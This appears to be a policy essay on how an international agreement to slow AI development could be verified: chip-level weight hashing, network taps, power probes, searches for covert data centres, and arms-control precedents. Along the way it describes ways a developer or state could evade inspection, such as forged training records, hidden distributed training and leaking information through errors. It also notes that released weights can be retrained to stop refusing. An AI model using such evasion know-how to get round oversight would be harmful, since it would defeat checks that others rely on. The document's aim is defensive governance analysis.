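1. At random moments, control software built into each chip pauses it and saves the part of the model's weights in its memory. The software also stores a hash of those weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change at all and that nobody can turn back into the data.
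2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with its settings, its data in the order used and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors only hashes of this record.
3. The inspectors choose chips at random from the directory and read their stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to identify the training run that produced it.
4. On a small computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, the inspectors load one saved copy of the weights, repeat the training up to the next copy and compare the results. They allow small differences because the hardware is never perfectly repeatable.
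5. Once they have confirmed the record, the inspectors check it against the agreement. They could add up the operations, examine the data or test the finished model.

The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10^25 operations. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of those used. If each chip in the run saves its weights about once every ten days, it has a 95% chance of having done so at least once in the past 30 days. Inspecting one random chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of catching the run, and 771 such inspections over the year have a 90% chance of catching it at least once.

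Using more chips for a shorter time does not help the company avoid detection. With 3,140 chips, it could finish in about 37 days. The inspectors would examine only about 77 chips in that time, but each would be ten times as likely to be involved in the run, so the chance of escaping detection would still be about 10%. Larger runs are easier to catch, and detecting one of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take only 60 inspections a year.

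Shavit estimated that it would take about 232 inspectors to monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of 10^25 operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold in a year, finding an equally capable model at the end of that year would take roughly 1,400 inspectors.

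Sampling also reduces the computation needed to check a training record by re-running it. Suppose a record has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them. Re-running 300 segments chosen at random would take 3% of the original computation and have a 95% chance of including a false one.

This calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which nobody has proved. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the method with forged records, and a state might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, and that developers submit a hash of their data before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will save. Inspectors would also have to exempt some chips until they could reliably distinguish AI training from other scientific computing.

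### When training looks like serving customers

Most of these methods work best on pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because most of its computing goes into running the model on tasks, and only a small part into changing the weights. A chip running a model on programming tasks for training does almost the same work as one running a model that writes programs for a customer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a traffic cap may not work against reinforcement learning, and neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning in their power tests.

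The two uses still differ in how often the weights change. A centre that serves customers loads a new model occasionally, but the copies in a reinforcement learning run need new weights repeatedly. Under a cap of one megabyte a second, sending DeepSeek-R1's full weights once would take over 15 days, which would make ordinary reinforcement learning across many groups of chips impractically slow.

A developer could get round this by training only a few of the weights. If it trained 0.1% of them, each delivery would take 22 minutes. It could also do everything inside one group, where the cap does not apply. A group of 128 H100s running at full speed for a year could perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is far too few to pretrain a model like today's best but might be enough to improve an existing one considerably. Power probes might catch the weight updates, since Kimpson's detector found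 episodes of ordinary training as short as five seconds. But a developer could do the updates on a few chips and use the rest only for attempts.

Shavit's proposal to submit the data in advance also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training. Inspectors could instead take a recorded attempt, run the same version of the model on the same task and check that it gives the same answer and score. They could then check that training on the recorded attempts produces the recorded change in weights. This would expose a false record, but inspectors would first need to know that the chips had been doing reinforcement learning.

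### Whether anyone can count self-improvement

Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, objects to Amodei's use of SALT as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement. SALT, the US–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s, limited missiles, which satellites can count. Sinha argues that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from anywhere, and that a centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside "exactly like one answering questions about recipes". Sinha adds that the 1963 test ban covered atmospheric nuclear tests, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not.

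Sinha claims that, from outside, a computing centre training a model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. This is true of satellite observation, but too strong when there are instruments inside the building, because probes and traffic caps can probably distinguish large-scale pretraining from answering questions. The claim is much more convincing for reinforcement learning and for AI agents that write code and plan experiments for the next model. Even a perfect training detector would miss those agents, because they are not training anything.

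Inspectors would have to look at what the AI agents at a declared centre were working on. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI servers, so that inspectors can later re-run a random sample. If they sampled 100 hours of chip time and found that 30 went to AI research, they could be 95% confident that the true share was between about 21% and 39%. With 1,000 hours and the same share, the range would narrow to between about 27% and 33%. The parties would still argue over which work counts as AI research, since a request to speed up a piece of software could come from a customer or from the team building the next model.

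Sampling could thus verify a limit on the share of computing power that goes to AI research, but not a limit on how fast AI improves, because one good idea could double the rate of progress without changing that share. The 1972 SALT agreement had a similar weakness. It froze the number of missile launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on their missiles. Sinha's objection therefore rules out a treaty that sets a maximum rate of self-improvement and relies on hardware to check it. States could still limit chips, training runs or research hours, but they would have to revise the limits as AI researchers learned to do more with each.

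### Checking without revealing secrets

A developer won't agree to inspections that could leak its weights, methods or customers' data, and an inspector won't rely on equipment that the developer could have rigged. A device that both sides trust would solve both problems, but Cankaya considers this nearly impossible between rival states. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

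Cankaya's design does not need a shared chip. A network tap copies the traffic on the cables into and out of a group of servers and sends the inspectors only hashes of it. A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the developer an identical copy of whatever the tap sends, so it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope because it contains no electronics.

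The developer stores the original data. When the inspectors pick a hash, the developer enters the matching data into a sealed system inside its own facility. The system contains one computer that the developer trusts and one that the inspectors trust. Both computers re-run the work, check it against the agreement and compare results. If both results show that the work was allowed, the inspectors learn only that. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the developer fails the check.

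*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the cables between a whole centre and the outside world. The tap also rewrites the timing and address details of each message, where someone could hide information. The researchers calculate that if a developer has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. But 0.1% of a very large centre is still a lot of computing. If the records represent the work evenly, 0.1% of a centre with 100,000 H100s is 100 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year.

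A tap on the outside cables makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the centre, but it does not stop the work itself. Inspectors could require the owner to erase all the memory periodically, so that no hidden model survives. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, says this would take about 24 hours on a current Nvidia system, or an estimated 43 minutes without the disks.

Some information would still leak. An inspector's computer could deliberately report an error, and each error could pass on one bit of information, so Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum number of errors. At 100 errors a year, stealing the 10^13 or so bits in DeepSeek-R1's weights would take about 100 billion years. But a 100-character sentence describing a valuable training method would take only about eight years, or less with compression. Methods are therefore harder to protect than weights, although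 eight years is a long time in AI.

A result may fail to match because someone cheated, but also because the checking software has a bug or a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the parties treat every mismatch as cheating, but if they excuse every mismatch, cheats will claim that their equipment failed. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more information, that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

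*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several other techniques, which involve different compromises. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but such proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a chip, are fast, but users have to trust the manufacturer. Partners on good terms can already use technology of this kind. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. China would probably be less willing to trust an enclave in an American chip.

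### Which layers exist

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent kinds of check, which they call layers:

| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Some versions are common; secure ones need new designs, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
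| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips; needs sensors and trusted clusters for re-running work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Ready; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Find inconsistent accounts | Simple and familiar; depends on how well people lie |
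| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other side's consent | Already exists; others may find its evidence hard to verify |

They think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. Combining the layers would help a great deal if they failed independently. Three layers that each had a 60% chance of catching a violation would then together miss it only about 6% of the time. But a state that bribed the technicians who maintained both the taps and the meters could defeat two layers at once.

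In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine five families of possible agreements. They find that states could verify some with existing hardware but would need major investment before they could verify others. They expect detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to meet severe political obstacles.

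Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, and that most other methods would need years of research. Two years later, researchers have tested power probes on a single chip and traffic caps on four chips, and the engineering firm Amodo Design has measured how fast different devices can hash network traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems with taps on the connections between chips, including whether the light signals need amplifying after a splitter and whether factories could make enough taps in time. Cankaya recommends starting with a pilot at a centre that only runs models for customers, which would leave the harder case of training for later.

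## Secret projects and the chance of finding them

Meters and network taps provide no information about a computing centre that its owner never declared. Amodei's main worry about slowing down also concerns developers outside an agreement. If US companies slow down by more than their lead over China, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*; CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He adds that these projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?*, 2026). He thinks that even if they avoided those risks, they could enable China to dominate democracies militarily.

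Amodei was describing projects that continue at full speed while US companies slow down. US companies could speed up again if they saw such a project catching up, but they could not respond to one they didn't know about. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that his essay sets out four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. A country that pauses completely has the most to lose from a rival that secretly continues, so a full pause would need the best detection. According to TechRadar, Amodei considers an agreement on a full pause "unlikely".

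### Three kinds of concealment

A party could hide a whole computing centre, do forbidden work inside a centre it has declared, or finish a model and keep it for internal use. Each leaves different evidence:

| Evidence | Hidden centre | Hidden work in a declared centre | Finished model kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Can reveal missing chips | No help, because inspectors already know about the chips | No help |
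| Satellite and heat images | Can reveal large buildings and their cooling equipment | No help | No help |
| Power supply | Can reveal unexplained demand | Little help without meters on the chips | Little help |
| Staff movements | Can reveal experts gathering at an unknown site | Little help | Little help |
| Informants | Helpful | Helpful | Often the best evidence |
| Intercepted messages and other intelligence | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |

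A secret project leaves the most evidence when it runs in a hidden centre, because someone has to buy the chips, put up the building, connect the power and hire the staff. At a declared centre, all of this is already in the open and doesn't reveal a secret project. Inspectors there have to rely on the monitoring methods described in the previous section, or on someone who works there to report it.

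A finished model is a file that can fit on a single disk. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 1.34 terabytes, and a few servers are enough to run it. Outsiders have learned about such models mainly from the companies themselves, as when Anthropic told METR and OpenAI told the public.

### How large a covert project would be

The compute needed for a secret training run gives a rough idea of how many chips and how much power it would use. During training, an H100 chip might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations therefore needs roughly 32,000 chips. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run draws about 45 megawatts.

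This is small for a modern computing centre. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws roughly 691 megawatts, about 15 times as much, according to Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about six each year. After one year of such progress, the same run would need only about 5,400 chips and 7.5 megawatts, which is as much power as many ordinary factories use. After a second year, about 900 chips and 1.25 megawatts would be enough.

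However, a project also needs compute for experiments. Suppose these take nine times as much as the final run, and the whole project needs 10^27 operations. With 32,000 chips, this would take 900 days. To finish in 90 days, the project would need 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts, about two-thirds of what Prometheus draws. A covert project therefore has to be large or slow, and both make it easier to find.

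The project also can't shut down its centre once it has trained the model. If it wants the model to do AI research, it has to run many copies of it, along with the experiments they design. The centre would then keep drawing power and employing people for as long as the project lasted.

A secret project would also need the newest methods to get the sixfold saving in compute. If declared companies made their methods six times as efficient in a year and the secret project learned nothing, it would need six times as much compute as they did to build the same model. In practice, it would invent some methods itself and might steal or read about others.

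How much a secret project could learn from other developers' research depends on the agreement. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes a deal between the United States and China, set in 2029, that would make all AI research public. Inspectors could then follow what every declared developer was doing, but so could a secret project. The plan therefore tries to get most AI progress from additional chips, which don't spread the way ideas do, and tightly limits research on algorithms.

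One branch of the scenario gives a covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that many H100 chips). The world has about 200 million, roughly half of which are used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the research computing power of everyone else combined. This is a severe handicap in an ordinary race, but it would matter less if the declared developers were holding back, because the covert project could work on algorithms the others had agreed not to develop.

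### Tracing the chips

Sales records are a good place to start a search. Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, manufacturers could supply new chips only to licensed customers, and auditors would check the deliveries. Chips already in use are harder to trace, although most are in enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. Investigators would look for the rest in the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them.

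The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's count of about 20 million, cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. That is enough for nine simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each, or more than 50 equivalent runs with methods six times as efficient.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well governments now track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled chips are missing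 from the public evidence, though intelligence agencies may know more.

A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips evades an American law, but it is not necessarily running a covert project. It may use the chips openly in an ordinary data centre, which it could declare under a future agreement. However, the same gaps in the records would let a government set chips aside before an agreement began.

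The manufacturer can't fill those gaps from its own records, because even if Nvidia follows every rule when it sells a chip, it may not know who has the chip after two resales.

Estimates of China's total computing power are too imprecise to reveal hidden chips. ChinaTalk puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, more than 90 times what the 10^26 run needs. If China declared 2.5 million and hid another 100,000, the declared total would still look plausible.

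Published estimates also differ in what they count as China's computing power. ChinaTalk says China has about an eighth of the world's computing power, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China. These figures can't both measure the same thing, because the United States would then have twice the world total. Part of the difference may be that ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services.

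### Remote access

A Chinese lab can rent computing power in another country without importing a chip. ChinaTalk estimates that these rentals and domestic companies together provide most of China's computing power.

A rule requiring licences for such rentals could both help and hinder the search for covert projects. Licence applications should create a record of who supplies computing power to whom, which investigators could compare with what the parties declare. But a rented chip in a friendly country is easier to inspect than a chip in China. If the rule pushed Chinese labs towards smuggled or domestic chips, they would have less computing power, but the United States could find it harder to see what they were doing.

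### Looking for buildings, heat and power

Epoch AI already maps large computing centres without their owners' help. Its researchers combine satellite and aerial images with land-use maps and permits for buildings and gas turbines. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large centre needs cooling equipment on its roof or around its walls. Jacobs explains that the researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter to estimate how much power the centre uses.

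The method can reveal unusual arrangements. At xAI's Colossus 2 centre near Memphis, for example, the researchers found that the company had put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. They could also follow the construction of many sites from year to year.

Estimates of power use based on cooling can be wrong by up to a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans run. An analyst who estimated a declared site at 400 megawatts could not rule out anything from 200 to 800, so a hidden 45-megawatt run there would fall within the margin of error. Images are much more useful for detecting a building than for checking what a known building does.

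Even noticing a data centre can be difficult. Epoch AI says that some centres do not appear in any news report, rumour or existing database, and presumably most of their owners were not trying to hide them. A government hiding a centre would also not publish its permits, so searchers would depend on images and on signs of unexplained power use, such as new power lines and substations. These would probably reveal a 450-megawatt project, but at 7.5 megawatts searchers would probably find too many legitimate buildings that looked the same.

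### People who know

Staff who know about a project can expose any of the three kinds of concealment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, notes in its *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms that whistleblower programmes have helped to expose misconduct in other sensitive industries. Intelligence agencies can also notice when well-known researchers stop publishing, leave their employers or move to the same remote town. These signs don't prove that a secret project exists, since people also change jobs for other reasons, but they can help an agency decide where to look.

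The chance that a covert project leaks depends strongly on how many people know about it. Suppose 1,000 people know and each has a 0.1% chance a year of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 63%. If AI agents do most of the research and only 100 people know, it falls to about 10%. Automating the research would therefore weaken one of the best ways to enforce a pacing agreement, while making the agreement more urgent.

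AI could help intelligence analysts search satellite images and trade data for anomalies. But *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will also produce a flood of noise and disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. It concludes that human sources will become more important. They may also become harder to meet, because counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a foreign officer will operate. If all of this is right, agencies will depend more on human sources at the same time as secret projects need fewer people, which leaves fewer potential sources to recruit.

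### Training spread over many small sites

A project could also use many small clusters instead of one large centre. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed halting dangerous AI development while leaving people free to use today's safer systems. The agreement would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which considers how to detect training spread over many sites.

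The registration threshold of sixteen H100s is very low. A cluster of that size running for a year could perform about 2 × 10^23 useful operations, one five-hundredth of a 10^26-operation training run. To finish that run in 90 days, a secret project would need about 2,000 such clusters, or about 340 if its training methods were six times as efficient. Each cluster would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a fast public car charger, so satellite images and electricity use would be unlikely to reveal one.

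But scattered training creates other evidence. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold DeepSeek-R1's weights at two bytes per weight, and training takes several times more memory than the weights alone. The project would have to train a smaller model or divide one model among several sites, which would exchange data constantly. Methods such as DiLoCo need much less traffic, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo on only two servers, so their results are weak evidence of how well thousands of distant sites would work together.

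Using more sites also raises the chance of discovery. Suppose investigators have a 0.2% chance of finding any one site during the run, and that the chances are independent. With 2,000 sites, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one, and with 340, about a 50% chance. They would then have to recognise that the site was part of a larger project, rather than one whose owner forgot to register it. Records of chip purchases and network traffic could help them find the others.

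Scattering a 10^26 run across many sites therefore seems a poor approach today, but it becomes more practical as methods improve. If methods became 36 times more efficient, 56 sites would be enough, and the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 11%. Like a fixed limit on training compute, a fixed registration threshold becomes less effective as efficiency rises.

### How soon searchers would find a project

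The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

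The estimate covers the period before the deal, not how long China could keep the chips hidden afterwards. The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan and remain very uncertain. Their range is best read as a warning that good enforcement could still miss a large project.

Time matters because a search that usually succeeds may still succeed too late. Suppose searchers have a 50% chance of finding a covert project in any year, spread evenly over the year. The chance of finding it within t years is

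1 − 0.5^t

If searchers have a 50% chance of finding a secret project within a year, and that chance is spread evenly over time, they have a 29% chance of finding it within six months and a 16% chance during a 90-day training run. To have a 50% chance of finding it before a 90-day run ends, they would need a yearly chance of about 94%.

In reality, the chance would vary, and a project is probably easier to find while its owners are buying chips and constructing a data centre than once the centre is running. If searchers have the same 50% yearly chance throughout a year of preparation and 90 days of experiments and training, they have a 58% chance of finding the project by the end. If the experiments and training take 900 days instead, the chance rises to 91%. Slowing a covert project, for example by keeping chips or research methods from it, therefore gives searchers a much better chance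 of finding it.

A long lead has a similar effect, because it gives searchers more time before a secret project catches up. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests. Anthropic blames the narrow gap partly on evasion of export controls and on distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both. If searchers had a 50% chance of finding a covert project each year, they would have a 50% to 75% chance of finding it within a lead that long, compared with about 31% within six and a half months. These figures are optimistic, because a project that advances while its rivals wait could close the gap sooner.

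### False alarms

Searchers also have to avoid accusing a country that has kept the agreement. Suppose analysts watch 2,000 industrial buildings that each use between 5 and 50 megawatts, and exactly one contains a covert project. Their analysis of images and power use has a 90% chance of flagging that building, but it also flags 5% of the others, so they can expect about 100 false alarms. Even if they know that one of the buildings contains a project, the chance that a particular flagged building contains it is less than 1%.

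They then check the flagged buildings against chip sales and staff movements. Suppose this second check supports 80% of correct suspicions and 2% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's. On average, two wrongly flagged buildings remain, and there is a 72% chance that the building housing the secret project also remains. Each remaining building has about a one in four chance of being the right one. Inspectors could visit two or three buildings, whereas a hundred visits to foreign factories would be slow and politically difficult.

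The second check also raises the chance of missing the project from 10% to 28%. And the analysts would not normally know whether a project existed. If they thought there was a one in five chance that one of the 2,000 buildings contained a project, each building flagged by both checks would have only about a 7% chance of containing it. That would justify asking for a visit, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. Such evidence is far more useful if the agreement already gives inspectors the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice.

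### Fear of what nobody has found

Failing to find a project is also evidence that none exists, though this evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a covert project, and its agencies would have a 50% chance each year of finding one if it existed. After one year without a discovery, the government should lower its estimate to 11%, and after two years to 6%. A government that thinks a secret project could be decisive may consider even 6% too high.

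Qian doubts that evidence alone will reassure the United States. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on benchmarks, yet many Americans still worry that China has some secret advantage the tests don't capture. Qian considers this more a psychological problem than a capability problem, and warns that the wish to get further ahead first can become a permanent argument against slowing down. That seems a fair description of how people discuss today's open competition. Under an agreement, though, the fear would be better founded while hundreds of thousands of chips remained unaccounted for.

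The danger of a hidden project also depends on what its owner could do with the model. Bauschard argues that Amodei moves too quickly from a lead in AI to military domination. To build and deploy drones, even an owner with a better model would have to obtain minerals, build factories, train engineers and move equipment into place, and other countries would probably notice much of that. Searchers would then have a second chance to discover the project before it changed the balance of power. They would not have that chance with cyberattacks, which need no factories, so an attack might be the first sign of a secret model.

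## Which agreements could survive imperfect verification

Since searchers can miss a covert project, the parties to a pacing agreement have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. Arms control negotiators faced the same problem with missiles and biological weapons. They usually considered verification adequate if it would reveal any violation large enough to matter while there was still time to respond. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the Senate in roughly those terms. This standard tolerates small violations, and large ones that take years to produce an advantage, but it requires that the other side can still act when it discovers the cheating.

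### Three treaties and what they left out

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, but they could easily mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out. The treaty easily survived imperfect verification, partly because states had little reason to cheat when they could legally test weapons underground. The two countries carried out more than 1,000 underground tests over the following decades. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of weapons. A pacing agreement that covered only very large training runs could likewise do little to slow AI development if companies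 moved to smaller runs and better methods.

The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers for land-based missiles, so 50 secret ones would have added about 3%. A violation that changed the balance would have required hundreds of new silos, which take many months to dig and are visible from orbit. Verification was therefore adequate for launchers, though not for the warheads that both sides kept adding to their missiles.

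The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian biotechnology work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

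This case should worry anyone who relies on informants. If 30,000 people each had a 0.1% chance a year of telling a foreign government, about 30 would have done so every year, but it took 14 years for one senior insider to get out. Many of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more lived in a closed country that punished disclosure severely. The convention completely failed the first half of the standard, since a huge violation went unproved all that time. The failure did less damage than it might have, because the United States still had nuclear weapons, which the Soviet programme could not cancel out.

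### Amodei's four levels

Amodei's September essay sorts possible agreements with China into four levels. HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* lists them, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A ban on using AI for plainly dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons.
2. Common tests for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a model.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to SALT.
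4. A limit on the pace of AI development as a whole, or even a pause.

Inspectors could check part of the bioweapons ban from an ordinary computer, by asking public models for help with a weapon and recording whether they refuse. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused such requests less reliably than American models. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a government's own laboratories were using AI to design pathogens, and the Soviet bioweapons program suggests that a state could hide such work for a long time. But a secret violator would gain little against a rival with nuclear weapons, and both countries would suffer if terrorists started an epidemic. A ban could therefore be worth having even with poor verification.

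Publicly released weights are an exception, because even perfect detection would come too late for a response. Inspectors would notice a dangerous release the day it happened, but nobody could recall the copies, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

**Common tests.** Developers could agree to run the same tests on every model before release. The parties would have to see each model's results and be able to repeat the tests. A developer that skipped them would save perhaps a few weeks, and its rivals could run the tests themselves once the model was public. Adequate verification therefore seems achievable for released models. Neither side would learn anything about models that a company keeps for internal use, so the agreement would do little to slow development.

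A speed limit would cover those internal models, but it is much harder to verify. Sinha pointed out that nobody can count self-improvement from outside. Inspectors would have to see what the AI agents in every large computing centre were working on. A violator would gain a great deal, because each better model helps to build the next. *Silly* (2026), from A Plebe's Site, quotes Amodei calling such a limit "very difficult" because of the military incentives. Sinha notes in The New Indian Express that the essay also concedes developers might find ways around limits on inputs.

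The parties could limit something countable instead. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding capacity. Of the limits suggested so far, this is the closest to SALT's limit on missile launchers. A hidden 45-megawatt centre would be less than 5% of a gigawatt, and a gigawatt of hidden construction would be very hard to miss. The cap would therefore meet the standard for power, but it would share SALT's weakness, since researchers could keep getting more out of each megawatt, as missile designers did with each launcher.

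Under a **general limit or pause**, the parties would need to know about every project large enough to matter, and the minimum size shrinks as methods improve.

A pause also gives a cheat more than a speed limit does. Suppose the honest side leads by L months and develops AI at a fraction p of full speed, while a covert project runs at a fraction c. If c is greater than p, the project catches up after L / (c − p) months. With a six-month lead, the times are:

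| Speed of the covert project | Honest side at half speed | Honest side paused |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of full speed | never catches up | 24 months |
| Three-quarters of full speed | 24 months | 8 months |

If the honest side needs two months to respond, it has to find the faster project within 22 months under the half-speed limit but within six months under a pause. A covert project with few chips could run well below half speed, in which case the limit would be safe even if nobody ever found the project. Under a pause, however, any project that keeps making progress eventually overtakes rivals that have stopped. These deadlines assume constant speeds, but a project whose own models speed up its research would catch up sooner. This matters most at the capability level where the parties are trying to limit that speedup.

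Companies that had accumulated better methods during a slowdown without using them could respond quickly to a violation. A rival that knew this would expect to gain less from cheating, so this unused progress would help an agreement survive imperfect verification, though it makes a slowdown more dangerous in other ways.

### A model of the race

The table assumes that somebody wants to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a state would want to. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields). In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions and can still win later, so pausing is closer to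 slowing down than to stopping permanently. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both.

A safe win is worth 1. The model has four parameters:

- **The capability gap, Δ**, is how far the leader is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage, W**, runs from 0 to 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. At 1, the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control, C**, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can exceed 1.
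- **Technological uncertainty, σ**, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

Depending on these values, the states end up in one of four situations. In *Safe Harmony*, each pauses whatever the other does. In *Preemption*, both race. In *Trust*, each would pause if it were sure the other would too, but would race if the other raced. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

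The boundaries follow from simple formulas. A state facing a rival that has paused will also pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

where P is its chance of winning when both make the same choice. Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. For two equally strong states, P is 0.5 and the threshold is about 1.6. A second formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced, which is about 8.9. Between those values the states are in Trust, and below 1.6 they are in Preemption.

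These formulas imply that Amodei's plan to slow down while widening the American lead could push the laggard to race. At a cost of 2.5, equal states are in Trust. If one state pulls ahead until its chance of winning is 73%, the laggard will race even against a rival that has paused, so both race. If the leader's chance rises to 88%, it is secure enough to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard still races. Both states fear catastrophe no less than before, but the laggard races because it would probably lose a careful contest and cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning.

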